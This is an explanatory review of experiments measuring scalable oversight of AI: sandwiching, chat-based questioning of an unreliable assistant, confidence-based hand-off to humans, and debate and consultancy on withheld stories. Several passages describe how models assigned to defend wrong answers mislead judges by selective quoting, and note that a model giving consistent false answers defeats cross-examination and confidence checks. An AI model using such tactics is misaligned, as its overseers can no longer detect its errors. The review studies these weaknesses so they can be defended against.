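# Sandwiching and Other Experiments for Measuring Progress in AI Oversight

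## Testing oversight before superhuman systems exist

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems in ways that keep working when the systems surpass their supervisors at the task. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues focused on limited human attention, which training has to use efficiently. Later work puts more weight on supervisors' lack of ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as overseeing systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

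The worry comes from how developers already train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. This depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people can't tell true from false, the training teaches a model to sound truthful, and it will be truthful only by chance.

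Most proposed remedies use AI models to help the overseer, the person or model that has to judge or direct a more capable model. For example, one model might criticise another's answer or split a hard question into easier ones. A protocol is a fixed procedure by which an overseer uses one or more models to reach a judgment. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production. There is therefore little practical evidence of whether they work, so researchers have to rely on experiments.

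Experiments that test whether a protocol helps people supervise a model are hard to design. If people can already check the model's answers, they don't need the protocol, and Bowman and colleagues concede that with current systems these techniques are often "both unnecessary and cumbersome". If people can't check the answers, the protocol will still produce verdicts, but nobody can say how many of them are right. A study therefore needs ground truth, meaning answers or expert verdicts that the researcher can score against and the overseer never sees, but the tasks that make scalable oversight worth having are the ones that lack it.

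Statistics can partly ease this problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that exceed any single expert's competence by using labels that only rule out an answer. For example, if every question has four options, a specialist who can't identify the right one may still be able to rule out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. A model with accuracy A will then choose the ruled-out option with probability (1 − A)/3. Multiplying the observed frequency of such choices by three gives an estimate of the model's error rate, without anyone knowing the full set of answers. But someone still has to identify wrong answers reliably, and that may not be possible for a system well beyond all specialists.

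### Cotra's proposal

A model can be better than one group of people at a task and worse than another. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers look for such cases and practise oversight on them, and most later experiments take this approach. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it was better than a particular group of people at a particular task.

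Her running example was medical advice from GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its training text contained far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also plenty of outdated or debunked research and a lot of amateur medicine from social media. Cotra thought it plausible that GPT-3 could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. Getting that advice was difficult, though, because by default the model continued a text in the style of whichever internet user might have written it. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and know when they had it.

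Her answer, called sandwiching, was to put the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and to look for ways of helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In Bowman and colleagues' medical example, people without clinical training have to prompt or train the model until it gives only appropriate advice. They may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. They might word each question in many different ways and accept only answers that are consistent and supported by sensible-looking evidence. That would probably filter out some nonsense, but it would do less against a popular misconception, which a model can repeat consistently.

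In other examples from Cotra, people who can't program supervise a model that writes short functions, and people who speak only English or only French supervise a model that translates between the two languages.

She had a strong preference for what she called "fuzzy" tasks, where no simple algorithm can score the model's performance. Go is not fuzzy in this sense. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, plays moves that top professionals might not recognise as good, but it can still learn from them because the rules determine who won. Health advice, summarising and storytelling have no such rules, so the training signal has to come from human judgment, which becomes inadequate once the model surpasses it.

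Fuzzy tasks remain a problem five years later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers improving the judges, by selecting and training them carefully or giving them interfaces that flag important decisions, but expects this to fall short because there is a limit to how good human judgment can get. Protocols that break a fuzzy task into easier pieces still require judgment on those pieces, and existing protocols have no good way to combine the uncertain, correlated verdicts into a verdict on the whole task.

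### Who does what, and when

Bowman and colleagues turned Cotra's idea into an explicit experimental design with three roles.

- **The non-experts** understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model doing it. They work with the model, using whatever protocol is on trial.
- **The model** has most or all of what the task requires. Used in the obvious way, however, it does significantly worse than the experts.
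- **The experts** can do everything that overseeing the task requires. They appear only at the end of a cycle, to judge how well the non-experts did.

The non-experts cannot use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written down. They are standing in for humanity facing a system that no human can check, so they can't rely on expertise that humanity won't have. If a researcher trains the medical model on clinicians' answers, the model may well give better advice, but the experiment is then ordinary supervised learning and is relevant to a world in which clinicians know best.

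Experts may train a separate copy of the model for comparison. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method by the gap between the alignment non-experts achieve and the alignment experts achieve. Its non-expert is a user who wants software but can't fully specify it or check the result. The model writes the requirements document, and the expert evaluator takes no part in writing it.

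A sandwiching experiment tests oversight only if the model is capable of the task but fails to use that ability. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small-to-moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning or putting worked examples in the prompt, can make it perform well. The reasoning is that such an intervention can't teach the whole skill, so the model must already have had most of it. A capable model is misaligned on the task if it still performs poorly when a user simply asks it to do the task. This definition doesn't require bad intent, so it would cover GPT-3 performing poorly because it is imitating an ill-informed forum user.

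No protocol can get good medical advice from a model that never learned the relevant medicine, and researchers who experimented on such a model would mistake its ignorance for a flaw in the protocol. The distinction between missing and unused knowledge is less clear in practice, because nobody has defined how large a "moderate" intervention may be, and enough fine-tuning will teach a model new things. Good task data for the capability check will usually come from experts, so researchers need expert material to confirm that the model is suitable for a sandwiching experiment, and must then keep that material from the non-experts.

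### Two loops and one attempt

A full sandwiching programme has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, look at what it does, and try again. Nobody tells them whether they are making progress. The loop ends when they are convinced that the model performs well.

Experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. They might find, for example, that the lay group's medical model is sound on common complaints but dangerous on drug interactions, which the group never thought to test. The researchers revise the protocol and run the inner loop again. At the end of this outer loop, they judge whether any version of this type of strategy is sufficient for the task and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would probably do.

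Bowman and colleagues want these revisions to produce techniques that let people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop, on a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. Once a system is better than every expert, nobody can run the outer loop, and people discover mistakes only through their consequences, if at all. A protocol that reaches expert quality only after four rounds of correction therefore still needs development.

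The experiment also tests the non-experts' confidence, because they decide when to stop. If a group ends up with mostly good medical advice but trusts all of it completely, it has failed in a way that an accuracy score alone would not show. With a real superhuman system, people would rely on that trust when deciding to put the system into use.

### Choosing a task

Most tasks are poorly suited to sandwiching. A good sandwiching project needs four things, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a model answers questions about documents that nearly fill its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The labellers, whose judgments provide the training signal, each see only a snippet of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The questions are simple, but answering them requires combining facts from different parts of the document.

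The project first needs an aligned metric, a way of scoring that tracks what the researchers care about and doesn't depend on the labellers. Getting one is easy here because other people can read the whole document and mark the answers.

The experiment also needs a model that can do better than its labellers. This model can, but only because the researchers don't let the labellers read the full text. People who would manage well with the full text are a weak analogy for people overseeing a model with more knowledge than they have. Choosing questions of the right difficulty is also hard. If one passage settles the answer, a labeller who sees that passage can easily check it. But the model may be unable to answer questions that depend on many passages, which was a serious concern with the models of 2021.

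A project also needs headroom, meaning that ordinary methods, such as training on the labellers' feedback, should fall well short of what is possible, mainly because they train the model towards the wrong thing. In the weaker version of this condition, a bigger model would also help, but a better objective would help a lot at the same size. In the stronger version, bigger models stop improving far below the best achievable performance, which is good evidence of an alignment problem. The snippet project meets the weaker version at most, because a bigger model would almost certainly do better. It may not meet even that, since a model trained on documents short enough for the labellers to read in full might generalise to long ones, leaving little for a new method to add.

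The last element is a plan of attack, which gives some reason to expect that a method, preferably a simple one, will beat the baseline. One plan for the snippets uses three models. A judge model learns from the labellers whether a snippet supports an answer. A second model reads the whole document and learns to pick the quotation most likely to convince the judge, and a third learns to choose the answer for which good evidence is likely to be found. This is a natural way to let people who see 150 words supervise a model that reads the whole document. It will work poorly when a passage matters only in light of two others, and nothing in it prevents the second model from picking a quotation that misleads out of context.

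The need for a metric conflicts with Cotra's preference for fuzzy tasks, since tasks that are easier to score tend to be less fuzzy. Experimenters have often chosen tasks that are easy to score. Bowman et al. and Michael et al. both used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so that an answer key could replace the experts. This makes experiments much cheaper, but Bowman et al. themselves call their setting relatively unrealistic.

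### Ways to make an overseer weaker

Two protocols recur in the experiments. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, the usual name for an overseer who chooses between answers. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate, a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The experimenter assigns the answer, which was wrong half the time in their study; in open consultancy, the model chooses it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding in everyday life whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

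Both protocols are useful for sandwiching because they let researchers elicit untrustworthy behaviour when they need it. A normally helpful model assigned to defend a false answer will argue for it as persuasively as it can, and the overseer has to cope with those arguments.

Researchers must still create the capability gap, the difference in task performance between the unaided overseer and the model. The option closest to Cotra's original idea is to recruit people who lack the relevant knowledge and give them, for instance, questions from professional exams. This option most closely resembles the future problem, but it requires a task where the model knows more than the participants and still makes plenty of mistakes. Participants also sometimes know more than expected.

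Time is easier to control. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a roughly 5,000-word story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants therefore had to rely on a model that had the full text.

An experimenter can go further and withhold the text altogether, which creates an information asymmetry. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues never saw the story, only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help. This makes the gap between judges and debaters wide, and the experimenter knows exactly what it consists of, but the judges lack only access to the text. A judge who could read the story would understand it, whereas a person supervising a superhuman system might see all of the evidence and still not follow it. For their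 main results, Michael and colleagues also had skilled human debaters play the part of future AI systems.

The overseer can also be a weaker model, an arrangement called artificial sandwiching. Once the set-up works, researchers can try a new strategy in hours, whereas a study with human participants usually takes weeks. But two models of the same family may differ only in ability, in which case the weaker one does best by passing every question to the stronger one and accepting its answers. This deference, in which the weaker model has no independent reason to think the answers are right, can earn an excellent score without any oversight taking place. To test oversight, the experimenter has to give the stronger model some incentive to mislead, which is one reason so many of these experiments use debate.

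## Experiments in which non-experts question an unreliable assistant

In the simplest protocol, a person who can't reliably answer a question chats with a model that often gets such questions wrong, and tries to work out which of its claims to believe. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, when nobody had yet tested Cotra's proposal. They wanted a simple baseline to compare with debate and other more elaborate protocols, and to find out whether existing models and question sets suited the design. They didn't expect chat to be enough to supervise superhuman systems.

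### People, the model, and people with the model

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. The questions came from two benchmarks (standard question sets for testing models), MMLU and QuALITY. Most MMLU questions come from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many need specialist knowledge. QuALITY questions are about the long stories that participants had only five minutes to deal with. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

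Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited two groups of five people, one for each benchmark. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The interface didn't pass the question to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask. On QuALITY, the conversation began with the text of the story. Participants could reset the conversation, which wiped it from the model's memory but left it on their screen. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from 25% (a pure guess) to certainty.

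The researchers also tested the model alone, using several methods. The simplest was to give it the question and the options and take the letter it assigned the highest probability. In the strongest method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained to predict human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model used that attempt to answer. For MMLU, the prompt in this method also included five other questions with their answers.

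| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four participants alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, strongest method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One participant with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four participants with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

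With the model's help, the average participant scored about ten points above the model's best result on both benchmarks. The gains over the same people's unaided scores were larger: 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The assisted and unassisted questions were different random samples, so chance could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The combined vote multiplies the probabilities implied by the four participants' stated confidences. Voting helps most when people make different mistakes. On MMLU, it added almost nine points when people worked alone and fewer than three when they worked with the model. This would be expected if the model was leading them to make the same mistakes, though four people are too few to be sure. On QuALITY, by contrast, voting added about one point to unaided scores and nine to assisted ones.

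### How participants questioned the model

MMLU participants soon learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions and background before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. They also asked the model separately whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation between options, and looked for contradictions.

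One MMLU question concerned a deed that restricted future building to plots of at least two acres. The participant asked the model to explain each of the four legal terms given as answer choices and to say which one fit this kind of restriction, then asked the full question in a new conversation. The model correctly chose "negative covenant" both times.

The model readily accepted corrections, which helped when a participant had spotted a real mistake, but it also went along with participants' misunderstandings.

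QuALITY participants had less time and hardly ever reset the conversation. They mainly asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or object they could look for in the text. Once they had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for instance by asking why a character had missed a party instead of whether he was there. The method worked less well on questions of interpretation, where the model tended to invent things.

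The QuALITY participants could check the model's claims against the story in front of them. On MMLU, participants could check a claim only against their own knowledge and the model's other claims, and Bowman and colleagues print a conversation in which these checks failed to catch an error. The question was which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant used techniques that other participants recommended: asking for background, resetting the conversation, and testing two of the options as true-or-false statements. Each time, the model favoured democratic or participative leadership. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer key has "authoritarian". Cross-examination only exposes errors that the model makes inconsistently, and the model made this one consistently.

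Access to the model also made people more confident, raising their average stated confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Much of this increase was justified, since their accuracy rose too. But the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY it reached the maximum on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were right. The voting rule exaggerates the overconfidence because it multiplies the four participants' probabilities as if their judgments were independent, when all of them had consulted the same model.

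The individual figures don't have this flaw, and they differ between the two tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. With the model's help, it fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY, where people could check the model against a text, and rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU, where they couldn't.

### What the experiment left out

In full sandwiching, the non-experts align a model that then does the task by itself. In this experiment, nobody trained the model further, and participants worked through each question by hand. Bowman and colleagues argue that success in this setting is nearly as good evidence as success in full sandwiching, because a developer could use the teams' answers to train the model. But the result of that training would depend on the quality of the answers. The combined vote got 22 of the 100 MMLU questions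 wrong, and about 16 of those errors had maximum confidence. A developer who threw out the uncertain answers would therefore still train the model on most of the mistakes.

The experiments used an answer key in place of experts, so they relied on published figures for expert performance. The 90% for MMLU is what the benchmark's creators assumed a committee of experts would score. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. Neither figure measures how well the same model would perform under careful expert supervision, which is the comparison the outer loop requires.

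A more serious departure is that participants saw the correct answer after every question. The researchers did this so that people could learn which strategies worked and would try more of them. But it also showed participants how much to trust the assistant, and spared them the hardest part of the inner loop, which is deciding without feedback that a method is good enough. The answers don't seem to have taught them much about the material, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. The assisted questions also came first, so anything people learned should have helped their unassisted scores. Even with this feedback, participants remained overconfident on MMLU.

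The researchers also excluded one participant from each group for scoring too well. Working alone, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. The exclusion follows from the design, which needs people who lack something the model has. But each of the two, unaided, outscored the combined vote of the other four with the model's help, and removing such people makes it harder to notice when assistance is useless.

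### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman's group credited much of the gain to the participants' questioning. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found that longer conversations on MMLU more often ended in wrong answers. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Each additional message was associated with roughly 7% lower odds of being right. People who reset the conversation also did worse. Accuracy was highest when participants had sent no messages, according to their shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026). The link between longer conversations and wrong answers also appeared in a replication that Bowman's group had run with a stronger model. It didn't appear on QuALITY.

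The transcripts would look like this if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A team that works this way can do better than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody catches the model in a mistake. But the transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. People probably talk to the model for longer when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped a little. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably contributed to the result.

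They describe the strategy in words, but a formula makes its limits easier to see. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions for certain, and knows which questions those are. Suppose also that the model is right with probability *m* on every question, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person answers the share *k* and defers on the remaining 1 − *k*, so the team scores

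*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*.

The model alone scores *m*, so the gain over the model is *k*(1 − *m*), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong.

If *k* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.572, the model's score on MMLU when asked directly, the team scores 12.8 points higher than the model alone. If *m* rises to 0.95 and *k* stays the same, the gain falls to 1.5 points. The team's score still rises from 70% to 96.5%, so someone who looked only at that score might think oversight had improved. On questions that no human can answer, *k* is zero, so the team does no better than the model.

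The formula closely matches the MMLU result. If participants working alone knew some answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, their unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43%. Putting *k* = 0.43 and *m* = 0.572 into the formula gives a team score of about 75.6%, and the measured score was 75.4%. Some of this closeness must be luck, because the model did better than 57.2% with good prompting, and because people and models tend to find the same questions easy, which leaves the person less to add. Still, the calculation shows that participants could have achieved the MMLU gain without any skill at judging the model's arguments.

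The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, compared with a measured 76.8%. The strategy was also much less practical there, because participants didn't know the plot of a story they hadn't read, and anyone who spent the five minutes reading had no time left for questions. Recchia and colleagues think this probably explains why the two benchmarks differ. QuALITY is therefore the better evidence that questioning a model can work, at least for people who can check its answers against a text.

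### Harder questions and a model that is usually right

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online to see what conversation with a model achieves when people know very little about a subject. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. When the researchers tested the model beforehand, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so anyone who repeated those answers would score 75%. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

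The model in the chat window was GPT-3.5. The longer paper's introduction to the study names GPT-4, the model used in the second study, but the methods section, the materials appendix and the conference version all indicate GPT-3.5.

Participants first gave their own best guess and then questioned the model for as long as they liked. They couldn't look anything up. The instructions included the techniques Bowman's participants had recommended, such as resets and separate true-or-false questions. Half the participants began by reading two arguments the model had written, one for each option.

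Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, which was significantly below the model's own 75%. Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. Guessing at random would have got about 96 right, so consulting the model left people worse off than guessing on the questions where oversight mattered. The overall score implies that they also failed to give the right answer on about 100 questions that the model had originally got right.

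Recchia and colleagues read all 72 successful conversations. In 20, the model simply supported the right answer, although it had supported a wrong one in the preliminary test. Another 12 succeeded for reasons such as slips and prior knowledge. In the remaining 40, the participant had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. So people can find the right answer by questioning an unreliable model, but the researchers point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another.

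Reading arguments for both options made people less inclined to follow the model. The group that read them was also significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the planned test found no benefit. People who didn't read the arguments gave better-calibrated probabilities, probably because trusting the model more is a good policy when it is right three times out of four. That advantage could easily reverse on a set of questions the model usually got wrong.

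### Research that strengthened wrong answers

These participants had spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside source to check the model against. The second study removed both limitations. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same subjects, except that the Lojban questions tested translation instead of grammar. Participants recorded an initial probability, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, revised the probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. This is open consultancy, because the model chose which answer to defend. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

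The research questions didn't help. Participants who received them scored 73% and the others scored 74%, a difference that wasn't significant. In the first of two recruitment waves, the group with the research questions did significantly worse. In the twelve cases where GPT-4 had been wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

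Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and again after they had researched it, even when the answer was wrong. This may be because many of them, according to their written explanations, had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and counted that in its favour. One participant, who had struggled to follow a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

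Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That may be right, but the participants' reasoning wasn't absurd. If a model is usually right and a search turns up nothing against its answer, the answer becomes somewhat more likely to be true. A wrong answer also usually contains many true statements, and each one a participant verifies seems to support the conclusion. The participants' research was somewhat informative, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. Separating bias from reasonable inference on poor evidence would have required a large group that did the same research without first seeing the model's answer.

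A small comparison group of ten people answered the questions using only web searches and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. They weren't randomly assigned, and ten people can't settle much. But it is odd that people with the web, GPT-4, and people with both all scored about the same, because combining the two should have helped if the web searchers and GPT-4 had been making unrelated mistakes. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

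People who evaluate a powerful model will often know its answer, or be able to guess it, before they start. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a model is telling the truth about being aligned. The evaluator has watched the model succeed at almost everything else, and may have an employer who would welcome a reassuring verdict. A protocol that works for a judge with no prior opinion might not work for this evaluator.

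The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret these results. In the debate experiments by Michael and colleagues, the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred would have scored 50%. In open consultancy with a good model, a judge who always defers is hard to outperform. When the conference version appeared, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any protocol with human judges had outperformed open consultancy by a frontier model. They add that their own null results cover two simple protocols on two-option questions and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

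### When a person adds something

Their results agree with earlier research on people working with AI. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse than the better one at making decisions, but did better at creating content. Adding people usually lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better than the people, while the combination beat both when the people were better. Among studies from 2022 and 2023, there was no overall loss or gain on average.

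Bowman's QuALITY result goes against this pattern, since the model asked directly was ten points better than the participants and the combination still beat it comfortably. So a stronger model doesn't rule out a useful human contribution. What matters is how the two compare on the questions where the person's verdict replaces the model's. Let *s* be the share of such questions, *a* the person's accuracy on them, and *b* the model's accuracy on the same ones. The combination then outscores the model by

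*s*(*a* − *b*).

In the answer-or-defer strategy, *a* is 1, because the person overrules the model only when certain. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants changed the model's original answer on about 23% of questions and were right on roughly 41% of those. Since there were only two options, the model had been right on the other 59%, and the combination scored four points lower than the model alone. The gain does not depend on how accurate either is on the remaining questions, so a person can still improve on a model that is far better overall, provided that someone can tell which questions to hand to the person.

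In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a way to pick those questions. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine assessed each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that rating. The AI rater matched careful human labels on 87.7% of the sentences. Online participants matched them on 75.1% individually, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote for each sentence.

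But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain, since 14.6% of the sentences times an advantage of 10.8 points is about 1.6 points. The researchers chose the threshold from among those that worked best on the same set of sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

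They then tested nine ways of showing the AI's work to people rating the difficult sentences. When participants saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict, they did much better where it was right and significantly worse where it was wrong, so the overall gain wasn't significant. Showing arguments for both sides, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed, possibly because people ignored them.

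The only version that significantly improved accuracy showed people the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's own verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be chance. This version is similar to what Bowman's QuALITY participants did when they asked for a quotation and made up their own minds.

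In a further round with more ratings per sentence, Jain and colleagues combined this evidence with the confidence threshold and reached 91.3% overall. They compare that with the 89.3% from unassisted people in an earlier round, but some of the two-point difference could be due to practice, since many participants may have had more of it by the later round.

Handing over questions in this way depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. The confidence score measures how well its attempts agree, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 50 times, whether by mistake or deliberately, would score as certain and no person would see the sentence. This automated method shares that weakness with resets and cross-examination.

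Practice also changed the results. In a third wave with the same pool of participants, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Handing the uncertain sentences to people still gave higher accuracy (90.3%) than using the AI alone. But the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and participants who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now did worse than those who worked without help.

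## Experiments that create a gap between human judges and models

In the chat experiments, researchers only loosely controlled how far the participants' knowledge fell short of the model's. Bowman and colleagues had to exclude two of their ten recruits because those two did so well alone. To test whether a protocol can bridge a gap, researchers need to create one on purpose and know what it consists of. They have four main ways to do this with human judges.

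### What each kind of gap imitates

Withholding a text from the judge imitates relying on a system that has read far more than its overseer will, such as one that has read a company's entire email archive. But once a debater quotes a relevant line, the judge understands it as well as the debater does.

Limiting judges' time simulates a shortage of attention. Someone who has to approve ten thousand lines of new code by the evening may be able to check any one of them, but not all. This design doesn't capture what the person couldn't do even with more time.

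Forbidding judges to use tools such as search engines and other AI models simulates a question that no existing source answers. It also gives judges less help than real overseers would have, since real overseers could use reference works, software tests and perhaps weaker models that they trust. A protocol that fails without these tools might work with them.

Recruiting people who lack a skill comes closest to the real problem of overseeing a superhuman system, but researchers then need a model that has the skill and can use it to mislead. The people who oversee such a system will also presumably be the best experts available, not novices.

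These gaps differ most in what the judge can check. If a debater claims that a story contains a certain sentence, a computer can search the text for it, and an invented sentence will always fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the general condition that passing a check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. For example, an organiser can test the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking a randomly chosen requirement against fixed records. If the schedule has *J* requirements and violates at least one, the check finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*.

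A judge who lacks a concept has no such check. Suppose a model tells someone who can't program that a line of code removes duplicates from a list. Quoting the line doesn't help, because the judge can already see it. The model can explain the line, but the judge can't assess the explanation either. The judge can still look for contradictions, but nobody knows how likely that is to expose a lie.

### One withheld-passage question, step by step

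One question Michael and colleagues used is about *The Cool War*, a science-fiction story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov and an American colonel have surgery to look like each other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

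Two human debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote. A debater had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be quotations from the story. The software listed the quotations in story order and highlighted them, so the judge knew they were verbatim but had to rely on the debaters for everything else.

The judge started at 50% for each answer, and the debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The honest debater quoted a report that two Cubans were under arrest, that a cache of weapons had turned up, and that the Cubans blamed a "fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." This quotation is genuine and seems to settle the question, and the judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer.

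The judge then asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and asked the dishonest debater for more of the sale scene. The honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge moved to 60% for the right answer but still didn't see how buying weapons could lead to a frame-up. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he had taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The dishonest debater finally supplied more of the sale scene, including the moment the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. The judge ended the debate at 99% for the right answer, noting that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested it.

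Judges received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. Before the penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. A judge who gives the right answer 99% scores almost zero, and one who gives it 1% scores about −6.6. Judges therefore did best in the long run by stating their real beliefs, and by continuing only when they expected to learn enough to justify the cost.

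In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns. The judge suspected something was missing and asked what someone arguing for the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned the arrest, but not the planted invoice or the Cubans' complaint about a Russian. The judge ended up assigning the wrong answer a 60% probability. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the advantage of debate, so they show how an opponent can help but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

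### Judges who could skim the text

Earlier experiments with the same kind of story had found no benefit from arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. In one condition, workers had only the story. A second condition added short extracts that experienced writers had picked to support each answer, and a third added both the extracts and a written argument for each answer. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the extracts but no arguments.

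The researchers suspected that arguments might help only if someone replied to them, so they hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges were the better half of a group of 32. They had five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. With the story and the extracts, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time and incorrectly 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they answered correctly 72.2% of the time and incorrectly 20.7% of the time. Rewarding judges more strongly for abstaining when unsure narrowed the gap between the two conditions, and none of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant.

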